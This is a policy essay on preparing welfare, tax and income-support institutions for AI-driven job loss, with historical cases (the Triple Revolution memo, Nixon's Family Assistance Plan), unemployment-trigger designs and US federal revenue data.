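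Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still live well on a UBI or on income from capital. They call this "relative disempowerment", because people would get richer while losing influence. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a UBI could also set citizens against each other. If everybody lives on a fixed pot of money, each group has a reason to argue that others deserve less. He concedes that the groups could instead press together for a bigger pot.

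Ioana Marinescu's argument for agreeing early needs fewer assumptions. She told Rogelberg she worries that the people who benefit from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for everybody else's problems. An agreement to share the gains is a kind of insurance while nobody knows who the winners will be, but people who already know they have won would only be agreeing to pay.

The workers with the most reason to bargain now are badly placed to do it. Just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that the occupations most exposed to AI are the least unionised.

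### Voters, pensioners and citizens of oil states

Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments look after them. In *Won't Basic Income Give Too Much Power to Whomever Distributes It?*, Santens points out that American pensioners already had Social Security and Medicare when Congress gave them a prescription drug benefit. He says this is because older people vote in large numbers and have time for politics.

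Other voters think pensioners earned their pensions, an advantage that people who never worked would lack. But everybody would receive a UBI, so it would have even more voters behind it than pensions do. Santens's reply relies on votes, which protect people only while the government obeys election results. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated policing and surveillance would make it easier for a government to ignore those results or suppress protest.

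*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on their paper, raises a different objection, that even without wages people would still own the capital and could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The notes conclude that the likely danger is a few owners and officials ending up with too much power, not humanity as a whole losing it. That difference matters a great deal for the species, but not much for somebody who owns no capital. The notes also suggest dealing with the problems as they appear, when people will understand them better and can use AI to help, but this works only for people who still have some power at that point.

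Oil states offer some evidence, since their governments can rely on oil revenue instead of taxing wages. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe two decades of research that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions and slower growth, though many scholars dispute that oil is the cause. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments must pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. The paper exaggerates by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty". Citizens of the Gulf states often live comfortably on public jobs and subsidies, but they lack control over their governments. Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years.

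Norway is the usual counterexample, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it too. But Norway was already a democracy with strong unions when it found oil in 1969. Alaska's voters protected their fund's principal a year before the oil pipeline opened, and the principal has lasted better than the unprotected dividend. So people can receive an income without working, but they seem to keep it more reliably if they set the rules before most of the money arrives. That is a good reason to start early, even if you think democracy would survive the end of work.

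### The case against designing early

Predictions that machines would make workers unnecessary have a poor record. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), the US labour secretary James Davis asked in 1927 whether mechanisation "dispenses with" workers. Fifteen years later, American war factories couldn't find enough workers. AI may be different because it can do the mental work that people moved into when earlier jobs were mechanised. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) suggests that the optimists and the pessimists are describing successive stages of one transition. If this is right, anything a government sets up now will first have to work in an economy that still needs most workers.

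An early plan can also lock in the wrong institution. During the Second World War, the US government limited wages, so employers competed for staff by offering health insurance. Eighty years later, most Americans under 65 still get their insurance through a job, which makes leaving work harder. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a similar risk in the proposals in its June policy framework. Some measures that help in a short shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more closely to having a job.

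A generous scheme also reduces output more while people do most of the work. Suppose a permanent payment leads people to work 10% fewer hours. If labour earns 60% of national income, output falls by roughly 6%. If automation has cut the labour share to 10%, output falls by only about 1%. But workers may have lost the power to insist on a living income by the time automation makes it cheaper.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum, 1964

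In March 1964, more than thirty academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and civil rights. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would need less and less human labour, which would break the link between jobs and income. They wanted the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right, and to provide public works and training during the transition.

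Nobody turned the memorandum into a bill. Johnson had just signed a large tax cut and was preparing an anti-poverty programme based on training and jobs. Unemployment then fell from an average of 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, which made the forecast look wrong. In 1966 a national commission on automation reported that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general, and it blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand. It still asked Congress to consider a minimum income, because it thought poverty alone made a case for one.

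### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, 1969

President Richard Nixon proposed something close to that in August 1969, though his aim was to reform welfare, not prepare for automation. His plan guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income, about 43% of the poverty line. The first $720 of earnings did not reduce the payment, and each further dollar reduced it by 50 cents. A family earning $2,000 would have received $960, and the payment would have stopped once earnings reached $3,920. Only families with children qualified, and most adults who could work had to register for a job or training.

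The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it in November. Conservatives objected to the cost. Senator John Williams of Delaware showed that some families would end up poorer if they earned more, because they would lose other benefits. Southern politicians feared that nobody would take the worst-paid jobs. On the left, the National Welfare Rights Organization wanted the payment raised to $5,500 and opposed the work rule. Early results from the New Jersey income experiment suggested that people would keep working, but they didn't settle the argument. The House passed a revised version in 1971, which also failed in the Senate.

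In 1972, Congress guaranteed a minimum income to poor people who were old, blind or disabled, groups it didn't expect to work. Opposition to a wider guarantee might therefore weaken if machines left few jobs for anybody, but by then people would have lost the leverage that comes from work.

### Measures agreed now and started later

Contingent design is meant to avoid this dilemma. A legislature passes a measure now that takes effect when an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, crosses a threshold. The measure costs almost nothing if automation stalls, and the law is already in place if it doesn't. Legislators also vote on the measure before they know who would pay for it.

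Cheng and Schaal's roadmap divides the transition into phases. In the near term, they suggest wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, along with short-time work and better unemployment benefits. In the medium term, they would change the tax system and subsidise jobs in areas such as education and elderly care. Their long-term options include public ownership of AI shares and free basic services. They give no thresholds, so a government would have to judge for itself which phase it was in. Anthropic's framework does give some:

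| US unemployment | Some of Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|
| about 5% | capital accounts for everyone, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep staff |
| about 10% | longer unemployment benefits, basic payments when those run out, rules to slow job losses |
| above historical peaks | lasting income support and new taxes, with a UBI and public funds among the candidates |

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also proposes support that expands automatically, but doesn't name a threshold for expanding it. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that when a July 2026 workshop discussed the idea, some participants replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Since 1970, the United States has had an automatic trigger that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes that it can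 start late, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Support that starts late could miss most job losses from automation if Cheng and Schaal are right that up to 90% of them come in the first year of a recession.

The unemployment rate is quick and familiar, but it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 60 out of 100 adults have jobs and 3 are looking for one, so unemployment is 4.8%. If 10 lose their jobs and give up looking, a sixth of all jobs have gone, but unemployment rises only to 5.7%. Unemployment can also reach the 10% threshold without AI, as it did in October 2009.

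The share of adults with a job would catch those 10 people. To keep students and pensioners from distorting it, a government could look only at people aged 25 to 54. But this indicator would miss a cut in hours and couldn't distinguish people who were dismissed from people who chose to leave. In a successful post-work economy, employment would be low because people could afford not to work.

A falling labour share is a more direct sign that income is moving to owners. But it doesn't prove that workers are worse off, because wages can rise at the same time, as *Resolving the automation paradox* stresses.

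| Indicator | What it could trigger | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | quick, temporary help | rises in ordinary recessions, misses people who stop looking |
| Employment at ages 25–54 | longer income support | misses shorter hours, includes people who chose to leave |
| Labour share | a shift from taxing wages to taxing capital | can fall while pay rises, and statisticians often revise it |
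| Median pay | wage insurance | can rise because low-paid workers lost their jobs, as in spring 2020 |

A rule could combine indicators by requiring employment to stay low for two years while output grows, which would exclude most recessions. The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis could still have triggered it by mistake. By the end of 2011, American output was back above its 2007 peak, but the share of adults with a job was about four percentage points below its 2007 level.

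Raising payments in small steps would make such mistakes cheaper. For example, the government could pay every adult $50 a month for each percentage point by which employment at ages 25 to 54 fell below a set level. A one-point false alarm would cost about $160 billion a year, compared with $3.2 trillion for the full $1,000 a month.

A later legislature can also cancel a trigger. Between 2003 and 2014, Congress blocked automatic cuts in Medicare's payments to doctors 17 times. But Social Security's automatic increases for inflation have continued since 1975. An automatic payment to millions of voters is probably safer than an automatic charge on a well-organised industry, so the tax behind an automation dividend would be more vulnerable than the dividend itself.

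Some measures would have to start before any trigger is reached, because they take too long to build up. The US government is putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 4% a year above inflation, that grows to about $2,000 by the age of 18, or two months of a basic income of $1,000 a month. Cheng and Schaal cite the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want experiments with universal basic capital to start now because spreading ownership would take decades. Payment systems also take time to build. Anthropic notes that many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic. Replacing them would be useful whether or not AI causes mass unemployment.

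### Public budgets that rest on wages

The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) gives US federal revenue for the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, October to April:

| Source | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 1,760 | 53% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,071 | 32% |
| Corporate income taxes | 197 | 6% |
| Customs duties | 190 | 6% |
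| Other | 102 | 3% |

Individual income taxes include some tax on dividends and capital gains, so not all of the first row comes from work. But withheld taxes, mostly deducted from pay by employers, came to $2,228 billion, two thirds of the total. If pay fell by a tenth and nothing else changed, the government would lose roughly 7% of its revenue just as more people needed help. At its present size, corporate tax couldn't easily fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* shows corporate tax revenue falling from 3.5% of national income in 1962 to an estimated 1.2% in 2026.

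Other rich countries also depend on wages for tax revenue. In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each supplied about a quarter of tax revenue in 2023. Corporate income taxes supplied 11.9% and property taxes 5.1%, according to OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). This dependence has been growing. OECD (2025) attributes record tax revenue in 2024 mainly to taxes on labour, and The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the most since 2016.

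### Capital and AI that belong to other countries

A government that wants to tax capital has to stop companies from moving their profits abroad. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026, they agreed to exempt multinationals based in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, from the tax's main rules.

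Countries that own little of the AI industry have a harder problem. If foreigners own half of the capital in the ten-household economy, 90 of the 180 in capital income after automation goes abroad. A 30% tax on the residents' half raises 27, or 2.7 per household instead of 5.4. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality at home is the same whether foreign owners or autonomous AI systems keep the other half.

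The country could tax the foreign owners too, but it has little to bargain with if the data centres are elsewhere. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes a global dividend system to share the gains. No existing body has the power to tax AI companies for that purpose, so the system would depend on the United States and China agreeing to give money away. Poor countries would also need a way to deliver the payments. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection.

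### Voters and governments at the end of 2026

About three quarters of American adults fear that AI will lead to job losses, according to a Brookings average of several polls. People who fear job losses do not necessarily support a universal basic income (UBI). In a Pew Research Center survey in the summer of 2020, 45% of Americans favoured a UBI of $1,000 a month and 54% opposed it, though two thirds of those under 30 were in favour. Swiss voters rejected a basic income in 2016 by 77% to 23%, and in October 2025 voters in Hamburg rejected even a trial.

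Shorter working weeks are popular until people consider the economic consequences. In a 2023 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 77% of American workers said a four-day week would be good for their wellbeing, but the question described four ten-hour days. Swiss voters rejected a 36-hour week in 2002 and a minimum of six weeks' holiday in 2012, after employers warned that both would lead to job losses. Unemployment was low at the time of these votes and AI could do very little, so opinion may change if many people lose their jobs. Money alone may not satisfy those people. *What is Work For?* cites research in which welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from moving towards populist parties.

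Few governments have a plan. Brookings says that AI's effect on work was barely on the American policy agenda until 2026, and calls the proposals since then "a soup, not a plan". AI companies and think tanks have written many of the detailed proposals. About a third of the 46 people at the July workshop came from industry, and many participants doubted that their ideas would be enough to deal with rapid job losses. They favoured taxing the wealth that AI creates but couldn't agree on a specific tax.

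Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the agenda. Bills the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse, including those for the token tax, the Sanders fund and the 32-hour week. President Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

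None of those three bills would pay people enough to live on without a job. With unemployment at about 4%, Congress is more likely to agree on faster triggers for unemployment benefits or on larger capital accounts for children. Both would extend existing programmes, and voters would not have to accept a life without work to support them.
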